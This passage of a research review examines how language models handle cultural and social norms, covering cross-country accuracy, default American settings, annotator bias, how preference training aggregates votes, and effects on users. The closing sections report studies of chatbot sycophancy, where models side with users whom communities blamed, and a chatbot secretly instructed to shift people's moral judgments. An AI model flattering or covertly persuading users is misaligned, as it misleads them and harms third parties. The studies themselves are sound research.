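The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing on the mouth, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing. It was only 0.12 for bargaining and for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order of behaviours from highest to lowest correlation was nearly the same for the other three models, so the models share this weakness too.

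The behaviours near the top of the list were those that survey participants most often called vulgar. Across the 15 behaviours, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.88 with the share of objections that mentioned vulgarity. Societies differ more about some behaviours, such as kissing, which gives the models more to predict, but the correlation remained after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for the size of these differences. They had registered this prediction too before they tested the later models.

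One explanation is that travel guides, novels and newspapers often describe where couples may kiss in public, while hardly anybody writes down that talking on a bus is slightly less acceptable in one country than in another. If this is right, the models are weakest on the unwritten expectations that the case for norm models started from. But 15 behaviours are too few to settle the matter, as Eriksson and colleagues say, and kissing and flirting differ from the others in ways besides how much people write about them.

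A tourist who asks an assistant whether she can kiss her husband in a park abroad is likely to get an answer that reflects that country's norms. If she asks whether she can haggle in a restaurant there, the answer may be little better than a guess based on norms worldwide.

### Whether the local language helps

The survey used local languages, but the models answered prompts in English, so the results may understate the models' knowledge of the norms. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in the survey's languages, covering 30 acts in 16 societies. The correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The spread between societies also grew, closing 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall, depending on the model.

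A larger spread is an improvement only if the added differences match those in the survey. To check this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. When the prompts about each country were in its own language, the added differences matched the survey somewhat better for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, though within the margin of error, and no better for the other two models. The language of a prompt can change how a model uses a rating scale. If Turkish prompts produce higher ratings than German ones regardless of the country in question, using each country's own language will make Turkey and Germany look more different, even if the ratings reflect no better information about either country.

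Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clean test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so any effect of Arabic on a model's ratings applies to both. If Algerians rate an act higher than Saudis do by one point more than the usual gap between the two countries, an accurate model's ratings should show the same extra point. The four models showed an average extra gap of between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English, and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic. In effect, none of them could identify which acts Algerians and Saudis judge differently.

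An older study had already cast doubt on the idea that asking a model in the local language brings out more local knowledge. For *Can I introduce my boyfriend to my grandmother?*, Saffari, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,699 Iranian norms, which a language model drafted and native Farsi speakers corrected. Three Iranian annotators labelled each norm expected, normal or taboo, and the researchers used the majority label. In October 2024, they asked six models to label the same norms. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect performance.

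Naming Iran in the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 0.58 to 0.61 when the norms were in English, but only from 0.57 to 0.58 when they were in Farsi. The model also did worse on norms specific to Iran (0.55) than on norms that would also hold elsewhere (0.61). It gave the label "expected" to a woman travelling abroad without her husband's permission, which the annotators had labelled "taboo". These models are now several generations old. Much of the difficulty came from the label "normal", on which the annotators often disagreed.

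The question in the study's title shows how hard it can be to mark an answer wrong. Asked in Farsi, GPT-4o replied that the user could introduce her boyfriend to her grandmother, but should watch how her grandmother reacted and make sure that both were comfortable. This is misleading about Iranian norms, because introducing an unmarried partner to one's family is still taboo there, above all for women, but it may be good advice for some women, depending on the grandmother.

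### When nobody names a society

Most users don't say which society they have in mind. When no society was specified, the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested gave ratings much like those they gave for the United States, though Claude's were marginally closer to its ratings for Australia (an average difference of 0.16 points, compared with 0.17 for the United States).

The models seem to assume American, or at least English-speaking, norms when no country is specified. The United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were among the closest matches to their answers. The match with the United States could have arisen without any preference for America if the models' profile of the country were close to their average for the world. The researchers ruled this out by ranking the models' 90 national profiles by how typical they were, and the United States came between 40th and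 81st.

However, these default ratings were not especially close to the ones Americans gave in the survey, even though the models' predictions of American ratings correlated highly with the real ones. A high correlation requires only that the acts come in the right order with about the right relative gaps. The distance between two sets of ratings also depends on their level and spread, and the models' ratings were too harsh and too extreme. A default that is too harsh may be closer to the ratings of a stricter society than to those of the United States.

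The evidence therefore supports one part of the charge of American bias, that models default to an American setting. There is only weak evidence for the other part, that they apply the norms Americans actually hold to everyone. A Nigerian user may well get an answer suited to an American setting, but many Americans would not recognise the norms in it as their own. Training a model on better American data would make its default more accurate for Americans but would not improve its answers for Nigerian users.

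The models also make mistakes about Western societies. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on research in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. Across the 90 societies, the models' errors were smaller for richer and more developed ones, but much of that difference disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. The models were also no better at estimating how a Western society differed from the world average than at estimating how an Asian one did.

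Another study tested the default differently and found a different country. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions that did not specify a place, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models to be brief and to choose the place themselves. Depending on the model, 43 to 78 per cent of answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models chose Japan most often and two chose the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned both equally often.

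The two results are compatible, because a model can favor one culture in its examples and still apply the norms of another. It may pick Japan because a great deal of writing presents Japan as a distinctive culture, yet assume American manners when a user asks whether she may eat on a bus. Many of the study's questions were also about rivers, films or history rather than norms. The study is more informative about where the habit comes from. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found the first clear signs of it after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example answers, and not in the initial training on text. If default norms arise in a similar way, developers have more control over them than they would if the norms came from the internet as a whole.

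### Noticing a taboo without being asked

In all the tests of norms so far, researchers presented an act and asked for a judgment. Rao and colleagues did the same in NormAd, a test they published in 2025, using everyday stories based on etiquette in 75 countries and asking whether what somebody did is acceptable. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues report that even the best models did far worse than people, especially when the prompt left the relevant norm abstract or implicit.

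NormAd covers customs that the Global Study leaves out, but its yes-or-no format can miss errors that the Global Study detects. Suppose one society rates an act at −2.0 and another at −0.5. A model that calls the act unacceptable in both is scored as fully correct, although a visitor would want to know that the act will shock people in the first society and mildly annoy people in the second.

People seldom ask an assistant to judge an act. They ask for help with tasks such as planning a dinner or writing an invitation, where they may overlook a detail that would cause offence. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such requests for ten countries. It covers 20 sensitivities per country, such as the Turkish view that throwing away bread is disrespectful, and hides each one in five longer requests about something else. Two native speakers per country chose the final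 versions, and the models received them in the local language.

Ten leading models recognised the problem in 83.2 per cent of cases on average when the researchers asked about the sensitive act directly, but mentioned it in only 49.9 per cent when the act was a passing detail in a longer task. Every model did worse on the longer tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 76.1 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 72.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 68.2. Llama 4 Maverick scored 11.5.

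So a large part of the failure comes from the model not using knowledge it has, whereas for Algeria and Saudi Arabia the knowledge is missing. Unused knowledge is also harder for the user to work around. A user who suspects that bread is a sensitive subject in Turkey can ask and will probably get a good answer, but one who has no idea depends on the model to bring it up.

The average was highest for the United States, at 69.5 per cent, and lowest for India (37.7) and Türkiye (38.5). Each country had its own list of sensitivities, so India's low score may reflect a harder list rather than the familiar Western advantage. South Korea came second with 59.8 per cent, ahead of Germany, France and Spain. A quarter of the items concerned laws, such as limits on photography, rather than social norms. A model got credit only for mentioning the problem, so one that left the bread out of its plan without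 comment may have counted as unaware.

The models noticed more of the hidden problems when the request was in English than when it was in a non-European language, but for European languages they did better in the local language. Models that developers had built for a particular country did not do better. Most of the 27 that Choi and colleagues tested recognised fewer than 15 per cent of the problems, and several recognised none. Many were small, which probably explains part of the gap, but some large ones also did poorly, so a model can evidently be fluent in a country's language without having a working knowledge of its manners.

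## Whose judgments the labels carry and what aggregation removes

A model can match a country's average opinion and still be wrong about what many people there think. If the model was trained on labelled examples, its predictions of the country's opinions depend on who wrote the labels and how the researchers combined them.

### The 137 people behind Social Chemistry

Forbes and colleagues hired 137 workers to write and annotate their rules of thumb. Of the workers, 89 per cent identified as white and 7 per cent as Black, and 94 per cent had spent ten or more years in the United States. Slightly more than half were women, about two thirds were between 21 and 39, and 80 per cent had at least some college education. The dataset has an average of about 2,100 rules per worker, so one person's outlook could shape thousands of rules.

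The workers had to pass a paid test on the guidelines, and the researchers then reviewed all of their early rules by hand. This kept out careless workers, but it may also have favoured those who shared the researchers' idea of a good rule.

Even less is known about the annotators of Delphi's other training data. For two of its five sources, Fraser and colleagues could find out only that the annotators worked on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The annotators of the other sources fitted the usual profile of American workers there, who are younger, poorer, better educated and more often white than the population. Such workers also tend to lean Democratic, but none of the datasets reported its annotators' politics.

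Forbes and colleagues tested whether these characteristics changed the labels. They had 50 workers annotate each of 400 rules, then looked for relations between the answers and the workers' gender, education, income and other traits. The strongest relation was that women expected more people to agree with a judgment (coefficient 0.104). On the same question, the coefficient was 0.085 for living in a more urban area and 0.075 for living in a state that votes Democratic. Age and social class had no detectable effect. If these figures are correlations, as the paper describes them, gender accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in answers.

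These effects are small, but the test could not have detected some of the most important ones. When workers labelled how good or bad an action was, they were instructed to copy the judgment expressed in the rule even if they disagreed with it, so their own opinions had little chance to show. The test also covered only how people label existing rules, not which rules they think of writing. A worker with three children and one with none might label a rule about babies at weddings the same way, but perhaps only one of them would have written it.

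Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, obtained the demographic details of the 100 workers who labelled these 400 rules. Eighty-three were white and two were Black. The published results include no findings about race, and the sample was too small to show much about it.

Those 100 workers disagreed a great deal about how many people would accept each rule. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, their agreement was −0.032. This score can be low simply because most rules get similar answers, but it suggests that one worker's guess about public agreement is unreliable. Most rules in the full dataset have only one such guess, which may be why the models Forbes and colleagues trained could not distinguish widely shared rules from fringe ones.

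### Which Americans the models resemble

Santurkar and colleagues titled a 2023 paper "Whose opinions do language models reflect?", and Galarnyk and colleagues asked much the same about everyday norms. In August 2024 they gave 11 language models the 400 rules and asked them to estimate what share of people would agree with each one, choosing from five options from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. They then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group. With the clearest version of the prompt, the best models were about half a step from the workers as a whole.

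All 11 models came closest to people under 40, and nine of them to people under 30. Eight were closest to workers earning between $75,000 and $100,000. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models align with younger and wealthier adults.

The evidence on age is better than that on wealth. The other three models, including GPT-4o, were closest to the lowest income bracket, and none was closest to workers earning over $100,000. The $75,000 bracket contained only 15 people. All 11 models also came closest to workers who had never married and had no children, but these were the largest groups in their categories, and a few unusual people have less effect on the most common answer in a large group. The models are several generations old. The workers were also estimating other people's agreement, so the study shows which groups' estimates of public opinion the models matched best, and these may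 not be the groups whose own norms they match best.

### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that people in a country disagree about whether it is rude to ask a new colleague where she is "really" from. Group A makes up 70 per cent of the annotators, and 10 per cent of its members find the question rude. Group B makes up the other 30 per cent. Its members often get asked this question, and 80 per cent of them find it rude. The share of all annotators who find it rude is

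0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

If researchers pick three annotators at random and use the majority's answer, the label is "rude" with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

where *p* is 0.31. This comes to about 23 per cent. A larger vote makes the minority's view less likely to appear, and with 101 voters the label would be "rude" less than once in 10,000 times. The table shows how the result depends on who the annotators are.

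| Annotators | Find the question rude (per cent) | Majority of three says "rude" (per cent) | Majority of five says "rude" (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% group A, 10% group B | 17 | 8 | 4 |
| 70% group A, 30% group B | 31 | 23 | 18 |
| Half and half | 45 | 43 | 41 |
| Group B only | 80 | 90 | 94 |

The annotators' judgments are the same in each row. If group B falls from 30 to 10 per cent of the annotators, the chance that a vote of three will label the question rude also falls by two thirds.

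Majority labels can also contradict one another. If two groups of three annotators judged the same question, they would produce different labels about 35 per cent of the time. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe this problem in hate speech data, where one set of annotators may find a phrase offensive and another may accept it in a different sentence. A model trained on both labels is then learning from inconsistent data, even though each annotator may have been consistent.

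Some researchers discard examples on which annotators disagree. Bao and colleagues object that this removes the cases that reveal a conflict of values and teaches models to imitate a consensus that does not exist. In the example, three annotators would all agree only 36 per cent of the time. Only 8 per cent of the remaining labels would be "rude", compared with 31 per cent of the original judgments.

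Social Chemistry mostly avoided voting because most of its rules had a single annotator. In a dataset built this way, 31 per cent of the labels for the question would be "rude", so the data would include group B's view in proportion to its numbers. But a model that learned these proportions perfectly and then gave the most likely verdict would always answer "not rude", so the minority's view would be lost when the model answered rather than when the researchers prepared the data.

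*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, calls majority voting a site of discrimination and concludes that it typically produces a Western, white and male perspective. Earlier work cited by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) in *When the Majority is Wrong* supports the claim about race. It found that combined labels were closer to white annotators' opinions than to Black annotators', because few of the annotators were Black. The claim about men cannot be true of every dataset, since most of Social Chemistry's workers were women. A majority vote favours whichever group is largest among the annotators, so researchers can change which group it favours by choosing different annotators.

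### Telling error from opinion

Researchers have a good reason to take votes, because annotators misread sentences, get tired and press the wrong key. If everyone really agrees about an act but each annotator makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, it is right to discard the minority's answer, because a majority vote of three gets the label wrong only about 3 per cent of the time.

Low agreement among annotators can come from inattention, unclear instructions, ambiguous text or real differences of opinion, and the score alone does not show which. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports low agreement for two well-known datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.27 for naming the emotions in Reddit posts and 0.46 for identifying hate speech.

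One way to tell careless labels from settled opinions is to ask annotators the same question twice. They will usually repeat an answer that reflects a settled opinion and often change a careless one. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite a 2021 study that used each annotator's self-consistency to separate stable opinions from noise.

Researchers can also check whether the disagreement follows a pattern. If annotators choose one answer in five by tossing a coin, 10 per cent of a group will seem to find the question about the colleague's origins rude even if nobody in it does. Carelessness could therefore explain all the "rude" answers in group A, but not why group B's figure is 70 points higher. If knowing who the annotator is helps predict her answer to a new example, at least part of the disagreement is not random.

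A common method of correcting errors can hide such a pattern. The method, introduced in 1979, estimates each annotator's reliability along with the true labels and gives reliable annotators more weight. It works well when each example has one right answer. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a member of group B who repeatedly disagrees with the majority from someone who often makes mistakes, and it may give her even less influence than a simple vote would.

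Consistent disagreement isn't always worth keeping. An annotator may consistently misunderstand the instructions or dislike a particular group, but sometimes the people who disagree know more. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe research on tweets about gangs, in which experts from the communities concerned drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such experts are rare on crowdwork sites, so a majority vote would nearly always go against them. Statistics can show that a difference is real, but someone has to decide whether it reflects knowledge, prejudice or another norm.

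Some judgments change when annotators learn more about the speaker. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which people were less likely to find a text in African American English offensive when told about the dialect or that the author was probably Black. Researchers have also found that automatic systems overestimate how toxic text in this dialect is. Adding votes from annotators who lacked this information would only have increased confidence in the wrong label.

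### Predicting individual annotators

A researcher can train a model to predict each annotator's answer instead of combining the labels before training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues did this with BERT, an early language model from Google. Their best design used one shared network to process each text, followed by a small separate output layer for each annotator. Each output layer learned only from the examples its annotator had labelled, while the shared network learned from everyone's.

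They tested the method on two datasets. In one, 18 annotators had judged whether 27,665 posts from the social network Gab contained hate speech, with about three judgments per post. In the other, 82 annotators had identified emotions in Reddit posts, and the researchers used six emotions, such as anger and joy. Across the seven tasks (hate speech and the six emotions), the method predicted the majority's label as well as or better than a model trained on majority labels alone. The spread of its predictions also matched how much annotators disagreed better than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty did.

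A developer therefore seems to lose little accuracy by keeping annotators' disagreement. But the main test still used the majority's label as the right answer, so it doesn't show how well the method represented outvoted annotators.

Fleisig and colleagues argue that when a statement might demean a group, members of that group are usually best placed to judge whether it does, because they bear the harm and know most about it. Their system first predicts which group a text is about, then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. It uses the same 0-to-4 ratings of online comments as the jury-learning experiment.

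A model given only the text missed individual ratings by 0.88 points on average. Adding annotators' demographics reduced the error to 0.79. Adding their answers to a short survey about their online experience, such as whether they had been a target of toxic comments, worked equally well. With both, the error fell to 0.69, a reduction of 22 per cent from the text-only model. Predictions also improved by 33 per cent for how much annotators would disagree, and by 22 per cent for how the group a text was about would rate it.

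These gains are good evidence that the disagreement was not all noise. They are weaker evidence about groups' opinions, because the two kinds of information together nearly identified individual annotators. Fewer than 9 per cent of the combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator, so the model may have learned some people's personal habits along with their groups' opinions.

The survey result also has a practical use, since annotators may not want to reveal their sexuality or religion to a stranger paying them to label comments. *Beyond Majority Voting* proposes grouping annotators by how often they agree with one another, which would not require demographic questions.

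Fleisig and colleagues' principle also applies to manners. If the people who get asked where they are "really" from find the question rude, that matters more than whether the people who ask it mean well. The principle is harder to apply when both sides have something at stake. Neighbours can judge whether a blender at 5am disturbs them, but a nurse who has to leave for work at 5.30 may think they should put up with the noise.

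### How preference training counts votes

Most general language models learn from another kind of label. During post-training, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model then gives every reply *a* a score, *r*(*a*), so that the probability of an annotator preferring *a* to *b* is as close as possible to

e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)).

The language model then learns to produce replies with high scores. Researchers call the whole process reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

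Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when annotators differ in ways that the model has no data on, the scores follow the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. As a result, the majority's favourite reply does not always get the highest score.

Suppose a woman writes that she laughed at her grandmother's funeral, and annotators compare three replies. Reply X says that she was rude and should apologise. Reply Y says that grief often makes people laugh and suggests speaking to anyone who was hurt. Reply Z says that she did nothing wrong. Sixty per cent of annotators rank the replies X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X.

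| Reply | Against X (per cent) | Against Y (per cent) | Against Z (per cent) | Average (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Y | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| Z | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

X is most people's first choice and would beat either of the others in a vote. But Y has the highest average, so it gets the highest score.

This happens because each reply has only one score. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each reply, even if they get individual pairs wrong, so a reply with more total wins gets a higher score. In this example, the fitted scores imply that 58 per cent of people prefer Y to X, when only 40 per cent do.

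*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example about favourite colours and calls the result counterintuitive. But the result may be better than majority rule for a chatbot that answers everyone, because 40 per cent of people rank X last and nobody ranks Y last. In cases like this one, it is wrong to object that preference training simply imposes the majority's favourite.

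The Borda count has other faults. Its winner depends on which other replies are in the data, even if no user would ever want them. If the developers had left out Z, X would have beaten Y by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can also change the winner.

Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's average would fall to 40 per cent and X would win. Paid annotators working alone have little reason to do this, but an organised group giving feedback to a public chatbot might.

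### Where the majority does win

With only two replies to compare, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less often. Suppose that 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grants and 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning the grants would bring an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but the chatbot learns not to, because a comparison records which reply a person prefers but not by how much.

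Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if annotators differ only by random error of the same kind for every reply, because the scores then rank replies by their average benefit. So preference training, like majority voting, works well when disagreement is random but can go wrong when it comes from people's different circumstances.

A later result seems to bring back majority rule in general. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) note that developers usually pay only one annotator to judge each pair of replies. They prove that in this case, a reply that beats every other reply in the data always gets the highest score.

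But the "majority" in each comparison is then a single person. In the funeral example, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator judges each of the three pairs. X beats both other replies with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and Y does so with probability 0.4. In the remaining 24 per cent of cases, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so all three get the same score. Training follows the recorded votes correctly, but those votes may not match what most people think. A real model also learns from many similar prompts, which pools different annotators' votes and presumably moves the result back towards the Borda count.

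Xiao and colleagues also propose having several annotators judge each pair and training only on the majority's choice. With enough annotators for each pair, X would almost always win, and the 40 per cent who like it least would still get it. They also show that ordinary preference training fails a further test, group preference matching, which is meant to ensure fairness between subgroups.

### How much users lose

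The size of the loss depends on which replies annotators compare. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how far a trained model can fall short of the best possible average benefit to users. They attribute the single set of scores to a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone. Their results depend on β, which measures how reliably people choose the reply that is better for them. At β = 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one reply and none from the other chooses the better one 99 per cent of the time.

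Even then, if each user makes only one comparison, no training method can deliver more than about two fifths of the best possible average for some populations. Standard preference training can do much worse, especially when it must also keep the model close to its original behaviour, as developers usually require. These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often they occur.

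*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more reassuring. If annotators compare replies that are typical of the model before preference training, the trained model can be nearly as useful on average as the best possible one. If they compare untypical replies, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the replies are extremely untypical. So differences between users are not usually enough to make preference training fail on average.

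However, the average is a limited measure of success. A chatbot could serve 90 per cent of its users perfectly and the other 10 per cent badly and still come close to the best possible average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting disagreement, without knowing who the annotators are, by predicting a range of scores for each reply instead of one score. They tested this on data that mixed comparisons of which reply was more helpful with comparisons of which was less harmful, without labelling which were which. In one version, the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the data were only about helpfulness and 77 per cent when they were only about harm. For the mixture, the figure fell to 53 per cent, which showed that something unrecorded was influencing the choices.

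A developer could use such a range to choose replies cautiously, judging each by the low end of its scores. When the researchers did this, their model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one in 13 per cent of tests designed to trick it, compared with 25 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way on the same data. The same caution, applied to norms, might stop an assistant from suggesting that a user ask a colleague where she is "really" from, even though most annotators see nothing wrong with the question. But it would also give weight to a few annotators who strongly objected to women sitting at the table with men. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a range of scores does not show which objections deserve to count.

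## What default norms do to the people who use them

The charge that a default norm imposes one group's standards on everyone else is partly empirical. A default imposes something only if it pushes people in a particular direction and they give way, or if resisting it takes extra effort. Several experiments provide evidence on whether either happens.

### Writing more like an American

Autocomplete is a good test case because its users usually can't tell it whose norms to follow. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random,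 saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

The researchers scored how similar each Indian piece was to each American piece on the same topic, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average score was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. To measure how much each group's writing had shifted towards the other's, they compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. The Indians' writing shifted towards the Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' shifted towards the Indians' by 0.12.

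The email is the most informative task because it contains no dishes or festivals that would give away the writer's country. A simple classifier told Indian emails from American ones 82.9 per cent of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60.0 per cent when they had suggestions, little better than guessing. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change, since the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

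The content changed too. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with suggestions, called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival. The first festival the system suggested was always Christmas.

The similarity tests make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations when only 118 people wrote the essays. The participants also had little reason to defend their own style in a paid task for strangers. Someone writing to her real boss might reject more suggestions, or accept more to sound professional.

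### Who does the adjusting

The same experiment gives weaker evidence that the default burdens people who differ from it. Suggestions cut the Indians' writing time by 35 per cent and the Americans' by 30 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The Indians accepted more suggestions than the Americans (25 per cent compared with 19 per cent) but gained less speed from each one.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to edit the suggestions more often, in 63.5 per cent of tasks compared with 59.4. They tested this difference by resampling their data 100 times and treating the resamples as independent observations, which can make almost any difference look significant. The percentages varied by four or five points between resamples, so a four-point gap could easily be chance. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that Indians gave way to the default than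 that resisting it took them extra work.

Default norms could also burden people whose style differs from the majority's in their own country. Suppose an autistic employee who writes more directly than her colleagues asks a chatbot whether an email to her manager sounds rude. The chatbot can tell her in private how the manager will probably take it, so she doesn't have to ask a colleague who might think less of her for asking. But if it rewrites every email in the majority's style, she does all the adjusting and her colleagues never learn to read her directness as friendly. The chatbot could give her most of the help with fewer drawbacks by explaining how the email may come across and leaving the wording to her. Researchers who only asked such users whether they found the chatbot helpful would miss the drawbacks, including what the users' colleagues fail to learn.

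### Following moral advice

AI systems can shift people's moral judgments as easily as their prose. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment in which 1,269 Americans judged whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Each participant first read advice for or against pushing. When the advice came with an argument and participants knew it was ChatGPT's, 70 per cent of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 27 per cent of those advised not to. In the same team's 2023 study, the corresponding figures were 63 and 25 per cent.

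Removing the argument made no detectable difference (77 and 23 per cent), and neither did attributing the advice to an unnamed "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a painful choice. If so, the effect may be smaller for everyday manners, where most people already have a firm idea of what to do.

The experiment shows that people follow advice, but it doesn't show that a default pushes them all the same way. The advice dated from December 2022, when ChatGPT generated arguments for either answer depending on how the question was worded. Later versions didn't favor either answer. Every participant also received advice, so the results don't show how far anyone moved from the view they would have held without it.

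In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral subjects. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they didn't notice the persuasion.

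The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so the change in ratings could have come from the tendency of extreme ratings to drift towards the middle. The comparison acts would not show the same drift because they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled this explanation out. The larger limitation is that the chatbot argued to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant answering a question about manners.

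Suggestions can also change opinions without any argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2023 randomised experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy issues. Teng and colleagues cite a more recent study in which this happened even when people had been warned that the assistant was biased. A default norm would work more like these suggestions than like an argument, because the user is thinking about what to write rather than whether to agree.

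### Siding with the user

In personal conflicts, a chatbot's moral advice often favors the person asking, whereas critics of norm models fear that it favors the majority. Either bias matters if people follow the advice.

The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it had been wrong to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the user's "intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate.

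Research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, provides an example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, which also supplied many of Social Chemistry's situations. The community had blamed the poster in all the selected posts, but 11 models cleared the poster in 51 per cent of them on average. An earlier test, *ELEPHANT* (2025), found an average of 42 per cent across eight models, with a range of 18 to 65 per cent.

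Not all of these disagreements are errors by the models. The community's verdict is whatever the most popular comment says, and Cheng, Lee and colleagues note that their human baseline probably reflects American norms, so a model that cleared a poster might be applying the norms of another place. One way to check is to describe the same conflict from each side. If a model clears both people when each blames the other, it is probably siding with whoever is asking rather than applying a different norm. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) includes 1,000 such pairs. As its title indicates, sycophancy also depends on whether people use a model through its chat website or its developer interface, so results from one may not hold for the other.

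Cheng, Lee and colleagues also ran two experiments on how sycophancy affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the other, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the sycophantic group's average minus the other group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

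| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right participants thought they were | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. This gives developers a reason to keep the sycophancy, particularly since *ELEPHANT* found that the preference data used in post-training also rewards it. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

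These results, usually read as evidence against flattery, also support the critics of norm models. The experiments compared flattering replies with replies that blamed participants, so part of the difference may come from the blaming replies. In the imagined conflicts, those replies gave the majority's verdict. A chatbot that always gave the community's judgment might therefore move users towards it about as effectively as a flattering one moves them away.

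A chatbot that enforces the majority's norm may shame the woman who laughed at her grandmother's funeral for a harmless reaction to grief, while one that flatters her may tell her she has nothing to apologise for, although her mother is hurt. These dangers call for opposite corrections. On present evidence, flattery is more likely, and it harms someone who isn't in the conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

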